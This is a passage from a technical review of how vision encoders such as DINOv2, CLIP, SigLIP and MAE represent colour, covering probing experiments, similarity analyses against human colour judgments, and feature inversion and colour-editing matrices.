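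Chen and colleagues first converted each photograph to greyscale. Brightness can still hint at colour, since yellow things tend to be lighter than blue ones, so they also applied histogram equalisation. This spreads the grey levels of each image evenly over the available range. They averaged the patch tokens at each layer and fitted a separate logistic regression there, with five-fold cross-validation by object class. At test time, they averaged the predicted probabilities over all the photographs of a class, to get one answer per class. These are the accuracies at the best layer for DINOv2 in four sizes:

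| Encoder | Parameters | Colour | Greyscale | Greyscale, equalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 22 million | 71.1% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| DINOv2-B | 86 million | 77.0% | 48.6% | 43.8% |
| DINOv2-L | 304 million | 79.4% | 51.0% | 46.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 1.1 billion | 80.6% | 51.8% | 48.0% |

With no colour in the image, the probe on DINOv2-B was still right for 43.8% of the object classes, about three times the baseline. The base-sized versions of four other encoders gave similar results on equalised grey images: 42.4% for SigLIP, 41.5% for CLIP, 40.3% for MAE and 40.2% for Swin-V2, a vision transformer that processes images at several scales. The 95% confidence interval for DINOv2-B, 37.0% to 50.7%, includes all four figures, so the experiment doesn't establish a ranking. The results show that canonical colour can be read from encoders trained without any text.

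To check whether any trace of surface colour survived the conversion to grey, Chen and colleagues applied the same greyscale treatment to Visual-CounterFact, a dataset that pairs photographs of objects with recoloured versions, such as a blue strawberry. A probe for the new surface colour scored close to its majority baseline, so the treatment had removed most of that information. Probes for canonical colour scored well above their majority baselines, with similar results for the original and recoloured photographs. The grey images still keep texture, material and the pattern of light and dark, so a probe could use leafy texture to predict green without any recognition of the particular plant.

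### The link to object identity

Chen and colleagues also trained probes to identify the object among all 708 classes and tested them on one held-out photograph per class. In all five encoders, layers with higher object accuracy also tended to have higher canonical colour accuracy. In some encoders, however, colour accuracy was already high before object accuracy peaked, or fell in the last layers while object accuracy kept rising.

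A more direct test compared the two probes' predictions. If the object probe misclassifies a grey lime as a lemon, "yellow" is the wrong colour for the lime but matches the predicted object. In the later layers of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and Swin-V2, the colour probe's prediction matched the canonical colour of the predicted object in about 55% to 65% of cases, while the colour probes' best accuracy on the true labels was 40% to 44%. The colour probe therefore often seems to depend on the same features as the object probe, even when those features lead to a misclassification.

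Splitting the data by object class does not remove this dependence. A probe trained on lettuce and kale could label spinach green because spinach is another leafy vegetable. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, found signs of such a shortcut in a broader study of attributes. Using 1,854 kinds of object, they trained a linear probe for each of 278 attributes, including colours, tastes and uses, and tested the probes on kinds absent from the training data. The labels described what was typical of each kind of object, and the photographs were in full colour.

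After subtracting the score expected from guessing by frequency, the probes averaged 50.1 for SigLIP, 44.5 for DINOv2 and 15.4 for a SigLIP network with random weights. Gemma, a language model that received only text, scored 49.8, so a probe can predict many of the attributes tested without any image. Scores were also higher for attributes whose examples mostly belonged to one broad category, such as food or animals (the correlation was 0.59 for CLIP's image encoder). Oneata and colleagues warn that a probe may have learned the category instead of the attribute. Holding out whole categories, such as all vegetables, would be a stricter test of whether a probe has learned colour.

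These results affect how to interpret a colour probe's direction, which may combine colour with object type. Suppose an image's features represent surface redness along a direction **a**, and "a kind of object that is usually red" along a perpendicular direction **o**. Suppose also that in ordinary photographs, red things are at (2, 1) and everything else is at (0, 0). A linear probe trained on these two groups has weights along (2, 1), about 27° from the pure colour direction. With weights (2, 1), a red strawberry scores 5, a blue car 0 and a blue strawberry 1, although the last two are equally blue. Moving a blue car's features along the probe's direction to (2, 1) would make the represented car red, but also more like a strawberry.

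Training images that break the link between surface colour and object identity would correct the direction. If the training data include red cars at (2, 0) and blue strawberries at (0, 1), the direction that separates red from the rest with the widest margin is **a** alone. The randomly coloured digits break this link, but photographs of objects in their usual colours do not. Chen and colleagues kept only photographs that agreed with the canonical colour, so either surface colour or object identity could produce the 77.0% for DINOv2-B on colour images. Subtracting the 43.8% for grey images would not isolate the contribution of surface colour, because many objects can be classified correctly from either one.

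The difference between the two sources may also explain why model size had opposite effects on accuracy. On Chen and colleagues' colour photographs, accuracy rose with the size of DINOv2, from 71.1% to 80.6%. On Bianco's vehicles, it fell from 51.8% for the smallest model to 42.0% for the largest. Better object recognition helps a probe predict the usual colour of a strawberry, but not the colour of a car. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different features. One used averaged patch tokens from the best layer, and the other used the class token.

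### Where colour appears in the layers

In Chen and colleagues' grey images, canonical colour generally became easier to read between the early and middle layers, then somewhat harder in the final layers of MAE, SigLIP and DINOv2. Canonical colour depends on knowledge about objects, which takes several layers to form. Surface colour is available from the first layer onwards because the network's input is a linear function of the pixels.

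Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, looked for colour in single neurons of four 12-layer ViTs: a supervised model, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. For each neuron, an automatic method found the images that activated it most and used CLIP to choose the best-matching word from a list of 20,000. After discarding the less reliable labels, they had just over 300 labelled neurons per layer. Colours were the largest category in the first layer of every model, where the supervised ViT had 19 neurons labelled "green" alone. The share of colour labels then declined steadily to nearly zero in the last layer, where objects, animals and plants dominated.

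Despite this decline, the encoders retain colour in their final features, from which Bianco's probes distinguished ten hues with 93.7% accuracy in DINOv2-B. Colour is no longer aligned with individual neurons at that depth, but a linear probe can recover it from mixed coordinates, as in the earlier example of rotated axes. The labelling method may also undercount colour neurons because it gives each neuron a single word, so a neuron that responds to both red and fruit may be labelled "fruit".

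The task also affects how many neurons respond mainly to colour. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the ViTs to recognise bird species or blood cells, tasks where colour is useful, the share of colour labels increased.

### What training inside a VLM changes

Many VLMs start with an existing vision encoder and train it further with the language model. Chen and colleagues compared three such encoders before and after this training, using equalised grey images. They also probed the image tokens inside the language model. All figures are accuracies at the best layer.

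| Encoder and VLM | Property | Encoder before | Encoder after | Inside language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Molmo | Colour | 43.9% | 36.8% | 42.7% |
| CLIP, Molmo | Object | 65.0% | 26.2% | 59.7% |
| CLIP, mPLUG-Owl | Colour | 43.0% | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| CLIP, mPLUG-Owl | Object | 64.4% | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| SigLIP, PaliGemma | Colour | 43.3% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| SigLIP, PaliGemma | Object | 73.3% | 71.5% | 69.9% |

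In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, canonical colour and especially object identity became harder to read from the encoder, but both were readable again inside the language model. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery for objects occurred in the learned module that connects the encoder to the language model. That module gets all its image information from the encoder, so the encoder must still have contained this information in a form that a linear probe on averaged tokens could not read. PaliGemma's encoder hardly changed. A colour direction fitted to the original CLIP may therefore be unsuitable for a VLM in which CLIP has been retrained.

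A VLM's answers can also be much less accurate than a probe trained on its tokens. Chen and colleagues showed each VLM the grey photographs and asked for the object's typical real-world colour. Molmo answered correctly for 44.5% of the classes, close to the accuracy of the probe on its image tokens. PaliGemma was right for only 4.1%, although a probe could read the colour from its tokens with 43.2% accuracy. Part of this gap may come from how the model phrases its answers. When asked for the colour visible in the image, the three models correctly answered grey for only 15% to 23% of the classes.

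### Does colour augmentation remove colour?

Many encoders that learn without labels are trained to produce the same features for two altered views of an image. One common alteration, colour jitter, randomly changes hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. Without it, the encoder could match two crops of an image by their colours alone and would have less need to learn shapes. Jitter makes features that depend on the altered colours differ between the two views, so training should weaken the colour information in the encoder's features.

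Early experiments support this prediction. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) reports that stronger jitter reduced the information that features shared with an image's colour histogram. Accuracy at classifying flowers and food, for which colour is useful, also fell. *Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) replaced arbitrary colour changes with those caused by natural changes of light, from reddish light at 3,000 kelvin to bluish light at 15,000. Features learned this way gave stable accuracy under most of these lights. Combining them with features learned with ordinary jitter raised accuracy by more than five points on several tasks, which suggests that ordinary jitter had discarded something useful.

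A newer result on plants is consistent with this, but the effect is small. Moummad (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, trained encoders with different sets of image alterations and tested how well their features identified 4,271 species. When random greyscale conversion was added to the best set, accuracy fell from 10.35% to 9.83%. Adding blur instead lowered it more, to 8.76%. Species recognition also measures colour information only indirectly, since plants differ in shape too.

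None of these experiments used DINOv2, which also learns by matching altered views. Colour augmentation could explain its low accuracy on vehicle colours, but the supervised ViTs that did better also differed from it in training data and objective. DINOv2's accuracy on the coloured digits shows that its training did not remove surface colour. On the hue circle with the smallest differences, DINOv2-B did better than the supervised ViT of the same size (56.1% compared with 48.2%). Training the same encoder with and without colour jitter, then probing both versions on randomly coloured objects, would isolate the effect of the jitter.

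## Similarity measurements: how encoders arrange colours

Similarity measurements use the distances between an encoder's vectors for different colours, without training a classifier. They show whether the encoder places orange closer to red than to blue, whereas a probe can tell the three colours apart in either case.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two arrangements of the same items through their distances. For colour, it has four steps:

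1. Give the encoder N images that differ only in colour, such as flat chips, and keep one vector **x** for each.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of vectors. The usual choice is cosine distance, D(i, j) = 1 − cos(**x**ᵢ, **x**ⱼ). There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs.
3. Compute the distances between the same colours in a reference, such as CIELAB or people's ratings of similarity.
4. Rank the pairs from closest to most distant in each set, and correlate the two lists of ranks. This is the Spearman correlation, ρ. It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

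Suppose an encoder's distances are 0.01 between red and orange, 0.05 between orange and green, and 0.06 between red and green, while the reference distances are 20, 70 and 90. Both sets rank the pairs in the same order, so ρ = 1 despite the different scales.

Like a probe on the full vector, RSA does not depend on the choice of axes, but it has no probe weights to compensate if the space is stretched. Everything in the vectors that varies with colour affects the distances in proportion to its size, including features for lemons if a yellow disc activates them.

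Encoders can learn an orderly arrangement of colours without being trained to. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* describes networks trained to classify Munsell colours, a standard set of colour samples, under changing light. The training treated every colour as a separate class, but RSA showed that the networks had learned an arrangement that closely resembled the Munsell system.

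One difficulty is that references resemble each other. Colours that people give the same name are usually also close in CIELAB, so an encoder can match human colour names simply by matching colour distance. A partial correlation removes this contribution:

p = (ρ(m, f) − ρ(m, l) ρ(f, l)) / √[(1 − ρ(m, l)²)(1 − ρ(f, l)²)]

Here m stands for the model's distances, f for the human reference and l for ordinary colour distance. Suppose two encoders both correlate at 0.6 with the human reference, which itself correlates at 0.7 with colour distance. If the first encoder correlates at 0.5 with colour distance and the second at 0.8, p is 0.40 for the first but only 0.09 for the second, because colour distance explains nearly all of the second encoder's agreement with the human reference.

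### Eleven encoders and a model of colour names

Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, applied this method to eleven vision transformers. They derived their human reference from COLIBRI, a "fuzzy" model in which one colour can belong partly to several named categories. COLIBRI converts a colour to hue, saturation and intensity (HSI) and computes its degree of membership in each category, using curves fitted to a survey of 2,496 people. Nine hues, three levels of saturation and three of intensity give 81 categories, and black, white and three greys bring the total to 86. The model multiplies the memberships for hue, saturation and intensity, so a colour that is 0.8 red, 0.5 medium in saturation and 1 medium in intensity has a membership of 0.4 in the combined category. Each colour becomes a list of 86 numbers, and the cosine distances between these lists form the reference.

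Ordinary colour distance was measured with CIEDE2000, the current standard formula for how different two colours look. The images showed 330 Munsell chips, each as a flat patch and as a shaded sphere, which gives 54,285 pairs for each format. The table shows the correlation with COLIBRI (ρ) and the partial correlation after controlling for colour distance (p).

| Encoder | Training | ρ, patches | ρ, spheres | p, patches | p, spheres |
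|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-L | Reconstruction | 0.665 | 0.673 | 0.401 | 0.467 |
| MAE-B | Reconstruction | 0.661 | 0.667 | 0.384 | 0.455 |
| DINOv2-B | Self-distillation | 0.524 | 0.576 | 0.298 | 0.248 |
| CLIP-B | Language | 0.400 | 0.563 | 0.236 | 0.207 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 0.571 | 0.560 | 0.289 | 0.237 |
| DINOv2-L | Self-distillation | 0.444 | 0.548 | 0.171 | 0.227 |
| SigLIP-2-L | Language | 0.499 | 0.543 | 0.245 | 0.277 |
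| CLIP-L | Language | 0.394 | 0.533 | 0.213 | 0.193 |
| SigLIP-L | Language | 0.506 | 0.476 | 0.264 | 0.171 |
| ViT-L | Class labels | 0.510 | 0.457 | 0.169 | 0.163 |
| OpenCLIP-L | Language | 0.352 | 0.444 | 0.163 | −0.027 |

On spheres, MAE's correlation with COLIBRI was 0.67, and the best other encoder, DINOv2-B, reached 0.58. With colour distance removed, the correlations were 0.47 for MAE and 0.28 for the best other encoder, SigLIP-2. The 95% confidence intervals of the two MAE models did not overlap those of any other encoder on either measure. MAE's correlation was nearly the same for patches and spheres, while four of the five language-supervised encoders had higher correlations on spheres. Flat patches look unlike the photographs these encoders were trained on, so testing on patches alone would have made CLIP look worse than it did on spheres.

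The encoders differed much less in how they grouped colours into categories. Igali and Shamoi sorted the vectors into clusters and compared these with each chip's main COLIBRI category. Agreement was between 0.27 and 0.36 for all eleven encoders, on a scale where random clusters score about 0 and clusters that match the categories exactly score 1. MAE's clusters were relatively loose. Its advantage is in the graded relations between colours, such as how much closer a reddish orange is to red than a yellowish orange is.

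MAE learns by reconstructing pixels, and Igali and Shamoi suggest that this objective preserves colour better than objectives based on classes or captions. They present this as an interpretation because the encoders also differ in training data, model size and patch size.

Another reason for caution is that COLIBRI is a function of HSI, which is a simple conversion of the pixel values. The partial correlation controls for distance in CIELAB but not in HSI or RGB. An encoder whose representation stayed close to the pixel values could therefore score well on p without capturing anything specific to human colour naming.

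The results for individual layers fit this concern. Igali and Shamoi averaged the tokens at each layer of every encoder and recomputed ρ. All the models had some agreement with COLIBRI in their early representations, and the language-supervised encoders started with high values at the input embedding, where a token is still a linear function of the pixels. Their agreement then fell steadily with depth, as did DINOv2's. Agreement dropped sharply in ViT-L's middle layers and stayed low, while ViT-B's partly recovered. Only the MAE models did not lose agreement towards the output. Later layers of most encoders therefore move away from an arrangement already present in the pixels. Repeating the partial correlation with RGB distance as the control would show how much of MAE's lead remains.

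### The object's colour and the background's colour

Igali and Shamoi also trained linear probes on photographs, which contain many colours, unlike single-colour chips. The photographs came from MegaCOIN, a dataset that gives one colour term for the main object and another for the background. One probe predicted the object's colour and the other the background's. Comparing their accuracies on the same 7,744 images shows which colour is easier to read from an image's vector.

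| Training | Object accuracy minus background accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| Class labels or self-distillation | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Reconstruction (MAE) | 0.00 to 0.02 |

Language-supervised encoders gave the highest accuracy for the object's colour, and MAE gave the highest for the background's. Igali and Shamoi conclude that MAE represents colour for the whole scene, whereas language supervision ties colour more closely to the main object. The training captions may explain this, since they are more likely to mention a red car than the grey road under it.

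Part of the difference may also come from how they reduced each image to one vector. For MAE, they averaged the patch tokens, which weights each region by its area. For the supervised ViTs, they used the class token, and for the language-supervised encoders, the final embedding that training compares with text. Attention can weight both of these towards the object. The comparison of final embeddings on colour chips has the same problem, but MAE also led at nearly every depth in the layer analysis, where they averaged the tokens for all the encoders. There is no such check for the photographs.

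Igali and Shamoi also do not report splitting the photographs by object class, so the object probe may have relied partly on object identity. Object identity would help the background probe less.

Because the probes used only one vector per image, the patch tokens over the background may still contain its colour even when the score is low. Editing colour in the feature tensor involves those tokens, so the comparison does not show which encoder would be easier to edit.

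### Why CLIP comes first in other comparisons

Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) compared 16 networks with people's judgments of how similar 93 colours look, and got a different ranking. Only the CLIP models matched the human judgments in fine detail, according to *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026). In Igali and Shamoi's results, CLIP is close to DINOv2 and the supervised ViT-B, and well below MAE.

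The two studies used different human data. Judging the similarity of two colours is a different task from naming them, because two shades of green can share a name but look clearly different. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi also supplemented RSA with a stricter method, unsupervised Gromov-Wasserstein alignment. RSA uses the known pairing between vectors and colours. The unsupervised method uses only the two sets of distances and searches for the matching of items that best preserves them. Researchers then check whether red was matched with red. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) applies both methods to colour judgments from people and from GPT-4, a language model.

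An encoder can have a high rank correlation with human data but fail to match it colour by colour. Suppose an encoder and a group of people both arrange twelve hues in the same order, at equal intervals around a circle. RSA gives ρ = 1, but the unsupervised method has 24 equally good answers (12 rotations and their mirror images), and only one matches every hue with itself. The method can identify that one only if the circle has irregularities, such as the tight cluster of greens in the warped hue circle that *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* reports. Running both methods on the same encoders, images and human data would show which of these differences accounts for the conflict over CLIP.

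CLIP also does better in a test of colour categories. Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, tested networks on coloured shapes with an odd-one-out task. He used random colours to train a linear probe to find the one image in four whose colour differed. He then gave the probe two images in a test colour and one in a typical colour from each of two categories, such as red and orange. If the probe picked the orange image as the odd one, the test colour counted as red. He repeated this for all 28 pairs of eight categories and for 2,904 shapes.

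The categories from CLIP's vision layers agreed with human ones for up to 89% of the chips, compared with up to 76% for networks trained only to recognise objects. Choosing the nearest typical colour in RGB gave 68% agreement. Since the object-recognition networks had no language training, most of the agreement does not depend on language.

Akbarinia also tested 24 networks that had the same architecture and were trained on the same images, but for different tasks. The best agreed with people on 82% of the chips and the worst on 16%. Networks trained on semantic tasks such as object classification did well, while those trained on low-level tasks such as edge detection, denoising and autoencoding were near chance. MAE's training task is close to autoencoding, so this result is in tension with MAE's lead.

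Part of the explanation may be that Akbarinia measured categories, on which MAE had no lead in Igali and Shamoi's study either. This can't be all of it, because the low-level networks also differed from the others in the graded scores behind their categories. MAE has to fill in large missing parts of an image, which may require more knowledge of objects than reconstructing an image from a compressed copy. The networks also differed in architecture, and Akbarinia's had trained mostly on indoor scenes.

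Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, compared 21 networks layer by layer on patches that differed only in hue. They found that language training made colour representations more stable from layer to layer and strengthened minor category distinctions that networks without language training already had. This stability is compatible with the falling scores of language-supervised encoders in Igali and Shamoi's analysis, because a representation can change slowly between layers and still move steadily away from a human reference.

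Comparisons with brain activity show much weaker agreement. In *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, Xu (2025) compared 31 vision models with brain scans of 20 people who viewed nine colours. The average correlation was 0.020 when people only looked at the colours and −0.010 when they also judged similarity. CLIP training raised the correlation by 0.058 for a vision transformer and lowered it by 0.047 for a convolutional network. With averages this close to zero and only 36 pairs of colours, these differences are weak evidence about which kind of training makes models more human-like.

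### Colour thresholds

RSA over a whole set of colours depends mostly on large differences, such as those between red and blue. Ehab and colleagues tested small differences. A person's discrimination threshold is the smallest colour difference they can see. The colours that look the same as a given colour form a roughly elliptical region around it, and the size and orientation of this region vary across colour space.

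Ehab and colleagues tested about 50 encoders around 18 reference hues at four levels of saturation, with luminance held constant. They used CIEDE2000 to define an ellipse around each reference colour as the human region. They sampled 250 colours inside the ellipse and 250 outside it, all within a circle whose radius was twice the ellipse's longer half-axis. An encoder has no threshold of its own, since even a tiny change in its input can change its output. They therefore took the 250 sampled colours with the smallest cosine distance to the reference as the encoder's region. The score was the number of colours in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Because both regions always contain 250 colours, the score compares their shapes and does not measure how small a difference the encoder can detect.

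Self-supervised encoders generally scored highest, although the best score, about 0.22, came from AIMv2, a language-supervised encoder. Language-supervised encoders were at both the top and the bottom, and supervised ones varied widely. VGG16, an old convolutional network, scored about the same as much larger recent models. Ehab and colleagues conclude that current training does not produce human-like thresholds.

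The scores as reported do not support this conclusion, because 0.22 is below chance. A random choice of 250 colours from the 500 would include about 125 from the human region, for a score of 125/375, or 0.33. If the samples are spread evenly, at most a quarter of the colours outside the region are as close to the reference in CIELAB as the far tip of the ellipse. The 250 colours nearest to the reference in CIELAB would then include at least 187 from the human region and score about 0.6. To score 0.22, an encoder would have to place many colours outside the region closer to the reference than those inside. This suggests an error in the calculation or its description, so the ranking of training types is also uncertain.

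The comparison of training types also relies on few models outside the supervised group, with 40 supervised encoders, six self-supervised ones and five language-supervised ones. Perception Encoder is listed as language-based but is described as self-supervised in the discussion of the results.

The similarity maps around each colour do not depend on the score. In every encoder tested, they show that distances grow faster in some directions of colour space than in others. In DINOv2 and Perception Encoder, these directions often follow the axes of the human ellipses. OpenCLIP's maps are smoother and more diffuse, which suggests that it gives less weight to fine colour differences.

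### An orderly arrangement can still be curved

A high correlation in RSA does not show that colours lie in a small linear subspace or that a colour change is a fixed direction. Suppose an encoder places greys at equal intervals along a semicircle, with black at (−1, 0), mid-grey at (0, 1) and white at (1, 0). The straight-line distance between two greys increases with their difference in lightness, so the distances have the same rank order as on a straight lightness scale, and ρ = 1. But the change from black to mid-grey is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the change from mid-grey to white, (1, −1). Adding the first change to black twice gives (1, 2), which is far from white.

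Hue can similarly curve beyond the two dimensions that a circle needs. If hue θ lies at the point (cos θ, sin θ, ½ cos 2θ, ½ sin 2θ), the distances between hues have the same order as on a flat circle, so again ρ = 1. Yet a fifth of the variance lies outside the plane of the first two coordinates. An edit that rotated the hue only in that plane would leave the other two coordinates unchanged and produce a vector that corresponds to no hue.

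Testing whether colour occupies a linear subspace requires examining the vectors themselves and counting the dimensions along which they vary. *The Latent Color Subspace* does this for the image generator FLUX and finds three. Even this analysis can't show whether colour is separate from spatial layout if the images are colour chips, because every chip in a set has the same shape and position. Testing that requires recolouring images with varied content.

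## Reconstructing images from features and editing colour with a matrix

Photographs, unlike colour chips, let an experimenter check whether editing the colour in an image's features also changes the rest of the image. In feature inversion, a separately trained decoder turns the edited features back into an image, so the result of the edit can be seen.

### Colour in early inversion experiments

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted features without a decoder. They started from random noise and adjusted its pixels to minimise

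‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x),

where Φ₀ is the feature vector to invert, Φ(x) is the feature vector of the current image x, and R penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They applied this to a copy of AlexNet, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. Its first layers consist of two groups of channels that do not exchange information. Images reconstructed from one group kept mainly colour, while images from the other kept sharper edges and brightness. This division arose in training without anyone designing it. It is a coarse separation of colour from edges, and only in the early layers of one network.

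In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) instead trained a decoder for each layer. A decoder that minimises squared pixel error learns to output the average of the images that could have produced its input features. If those features do not determine the colour of a car, the average is a dull grey. Their decoders recovered the colours and rough positions of objects from every layer of AlexNet, including the last, which consists of 1,000 class scores.

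Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the deepest layers had lost both colour and position. The difference from decoder reconstructions probably comes from the methods. Optimisation can settle on any image whose features closely match the original's, and such images may have quite different colours. A decoder can learn to use even small differences in the features.

To study colour in the class scores, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple. AlexNet classified the red version as a pomegranate (93% confidence), the green one as a Granny Smith apple (99%) and the blue one as a croquet ball (96%). The decoder recovered the colour each time, relying mostly on the small scores of unlikely classes and little on the five highest scores. A decoder can therefore recover colour from features that have no obvious colour directions.

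Decoders can also add colour that the features lack. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted HOG features, which are hand-designed summaries of edge directions, computed from greyscale images. The decoder still often gave sky, sea, grass and trees their correct colours, because it had learned from its training images what colours such things usually have. It left some areas grey, such as people in one photograph, and occasionally produced a wrong colour. A correct colour in a reconstruction is therefore only weak evidence that the features encode colour if it is also the usual colour for that object.

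Newer decoders use even more information about what images look like. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) conditions a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the grid of features from convolutional networks and ViTs. Such a model can produce a realistic image where a squared-error decoder would produce a blur, but more of that image may come from the model's training rather than from the features.

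### Recoloured objects in transformer features

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024), Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues compared a supervised ViT with DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. For each stage of a model, they trained an inverse network to recover the previous stage's output, then chained these networks to reconstruct the image.

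Their test images came from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with outlined objects. They made six versions of each image by setting the hue of selected objects to red, green or blue, rotating it by 120° or 240°, or removing their colour.

In the ViT, the new colours remained visible at every stage, and the average difference between the six reconstructions stayed almost constant. In DETR, the new colours faded in the transformer's encoder and had practically disappeared after its decoder. Stop signs and buses instead turned red, bears turned brown, and a giraffe that was grey in the input turned yellow. Consistent with this, recolouring whole images lowered the ViT's classification accuracy but did not affect DETR's object detection.

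The yellow giraffe suggests that DETR's later features had lost the surface colour, but those features did not necessarily contain yellow. When Rathjens and colleagues trained a single decoder to reconstruct pixels from DETR's features, instead of a chain of inverse networks, the reconstructions were greyish. They explain that the chained networks have to fill in missing information with plausible content at intermediate stages. Some of the typical colours may therefore come from the inverse networks.

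DETR's architecture seems to affect its reconstructions more than its task or training data do. A DETR trained to classify images also shifted colours towards typical ones, and shortening its convolutional part made the reconstructions more faithful. A second ViT, trained on a smaller dataset, preserved details much as the first one did. So it is plausible that other ViT encoders also keep surface colour in their patch tokens, where an editor could change it.

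### The red-blue swap in feature space

Allakhverdov and colleagues edited the features themselves. They trained a decoder, which they call a reconstructor, to restore images from the feature tensor of a frozen encoder. The reconstructor receives only tokens normalised to a fixed length. Training took 40 passes through the data and 6 to 24 hours on three A100 GPUs, depending on image resolution.

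They first used the reconstructor to compare SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP2. SigLIP is trained to match images with text, and SigLIP2 adds captioning, self-distillation and the prediction of masked content. They used two other encoders, a CLIP model and a larger SigLIP2 model, to measure how similar each reconstruction was to the original photograph. By both measures, reconstructions from SigLIP2 were significantly closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested. These scores compare the overall content of two images, so they are a poor measure of colour accuracy.

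For the colour experiments, Allakhverdov and colleagues drew 1,024 photographs at random from COCO's validation set, made a copy of each with the red and blue channels swapped, and ran both versions through SigLIP2. They paired each token of a photograph with the token at the same position in the copy. An image at a resolution of 224 pixels has 196 tokens, which gives about 200,000 pairs in total. Each pair supplies 768 equations, so together they supply about 154 million for a matrix with 589,824 entries, and the matrix therefore has little capacity to memorise the examples.

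They fitted one matrix to turn each token into its partner. To test it, they applied the matrix to every token of a new photograph and passed the result through the reconstructor. The resulting image looked nearly identical to a reconstruction from the features of the swapped photograph.

### What the swap does to a pixel

Take a pixel with red 200, green 50 and blue 30, which is a strong red. Swapping red and blue turns it into (30, 50, 200), a strong blue. Written in terms of sums and differences, only one of its three components changes:

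| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Red plus blue | 230 | 230 |
| Green | 50 | 50 |
| Red minus blue | 170 | −170 |

These components correspond to three perpendicular directions in RGB space: (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). A direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor that scales it is its eigenvalue. The swap's eigenvalues for these three directions are 1, 1 and −1, respectively.

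Swapping a pixel's red and blue channels is a reflection, although Allakhverdov and colleagues describe the operations that control colour as rotations. The swap has determinant −1, whereas a rotation has determinant 1. It takes a hue θ to 240° − θ, so red and blue change places, as do yellow and cyan, while green and magenta don't change.

A true rotation would replace red with green, green with blue and blue with red, turning every hue by 120°. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. A matrix fitted to this change should have eigenvalues close to this complex pair, which would show that a step in hue rotates a plane in feature space. The red-blue swap cannot show this, because reversing a sign needs only one dimension.

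### Fitting an orthogonal matrix

Allakhverdov and colleagues expected the matrix in feature space to share two properties with the swap in pixel space. It should preserve lengths, and applying it twice should restore the original. The first property means that the matrix, Q, is orthogonal, and finding the best such matrix is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. For tokens **x**ᵢ and their partners **y**ᵢ, the task is to minimise

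Σᵢ ‖Q**x**ᵢ − **y**ᵢ‖², subject to QᵀQ = I.

The solution has four steps:

1. Expand the square into ‖Q**x**‖² + ‖**y**‖² − 2**y** · Q**x**. Since Q preserves lengths, only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to maximise the sum of **y**ᵢ · Q**x**ᵢ. When all tokens have the same length, this also maximises the average cosine between the predicted tokens and the real ones.
2. Add up all the pairs in one matrix, M = Σᵢ **y**ᵢ**x**ᵢᵀ.
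3. Factor M into USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. This is the singular value decomposition.
4. Replace every diagonal entry of S with 1, which gives Q = UVᵀ.

In a two-dimensional example, let the first coordinate be red minus blue and the second be everything else. The tokens (3, 4) and (4, −3) have the partners (−3, 4) and (−4, −3). Adding up the two pairs gives a matrix M with −25 and 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Q then has −1 and 1 on its diagonal, so it flips the sign of the colour coordinate and leaves the other unchanged.

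M does not record where a pair was in the image, so shuffling the tokens of a photograph and its copy in the same order would leave M and Q unchanged.

The second property, that applying Q twice restores the original, means that Q² = I. If **v** is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, applying Q twice multiplies **v** by λ², so λ² = 1 and λ is either 1 or −1. An orthogonal matrix satisfies Q² = I exactly when it is symmetric, which Allakhverdov and colleagues call self-conjugated. They projected the Procrustes solution onto the matrices with this property.

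One way to make such a projection is to average Q with its transpose and then round each eigenvalue to 1 or −1. The resulting matrix would leave a plane that Q rotated by 30° unchanged and reverse every vector in a plane that Q rotated by 150°. Because the constraint allows only the eigenvalues 1 and −1, finding only those values is not evidence about the encoder.

### Three operators and their eigenvalues

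Eigenvalues are evidence only when the fit allows other values. Allakhverdov and colleagues compared three operators with progressively weaker constraints. The last column of this table shows the expected effect in any direction where the swap changes the features unpredictably.

| Operator | Possible eigenvalues | Effect of unpredictable changes |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal and self-inverse | 1 and −1 | Hidden by the constraint |
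| Orthogonal | Any complex number of magnitude 1 | Eigenvalues scattered around the unit circle |
| Linear, fitted by regression | Any complex number | Eigenvalues pulled towards 0 |

The eigenvalues of all three operators lay along the real axis, mostly near 1 or −1. Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the small deviations to noise in the features. Reconstructions with the three operators looked nearly identical.

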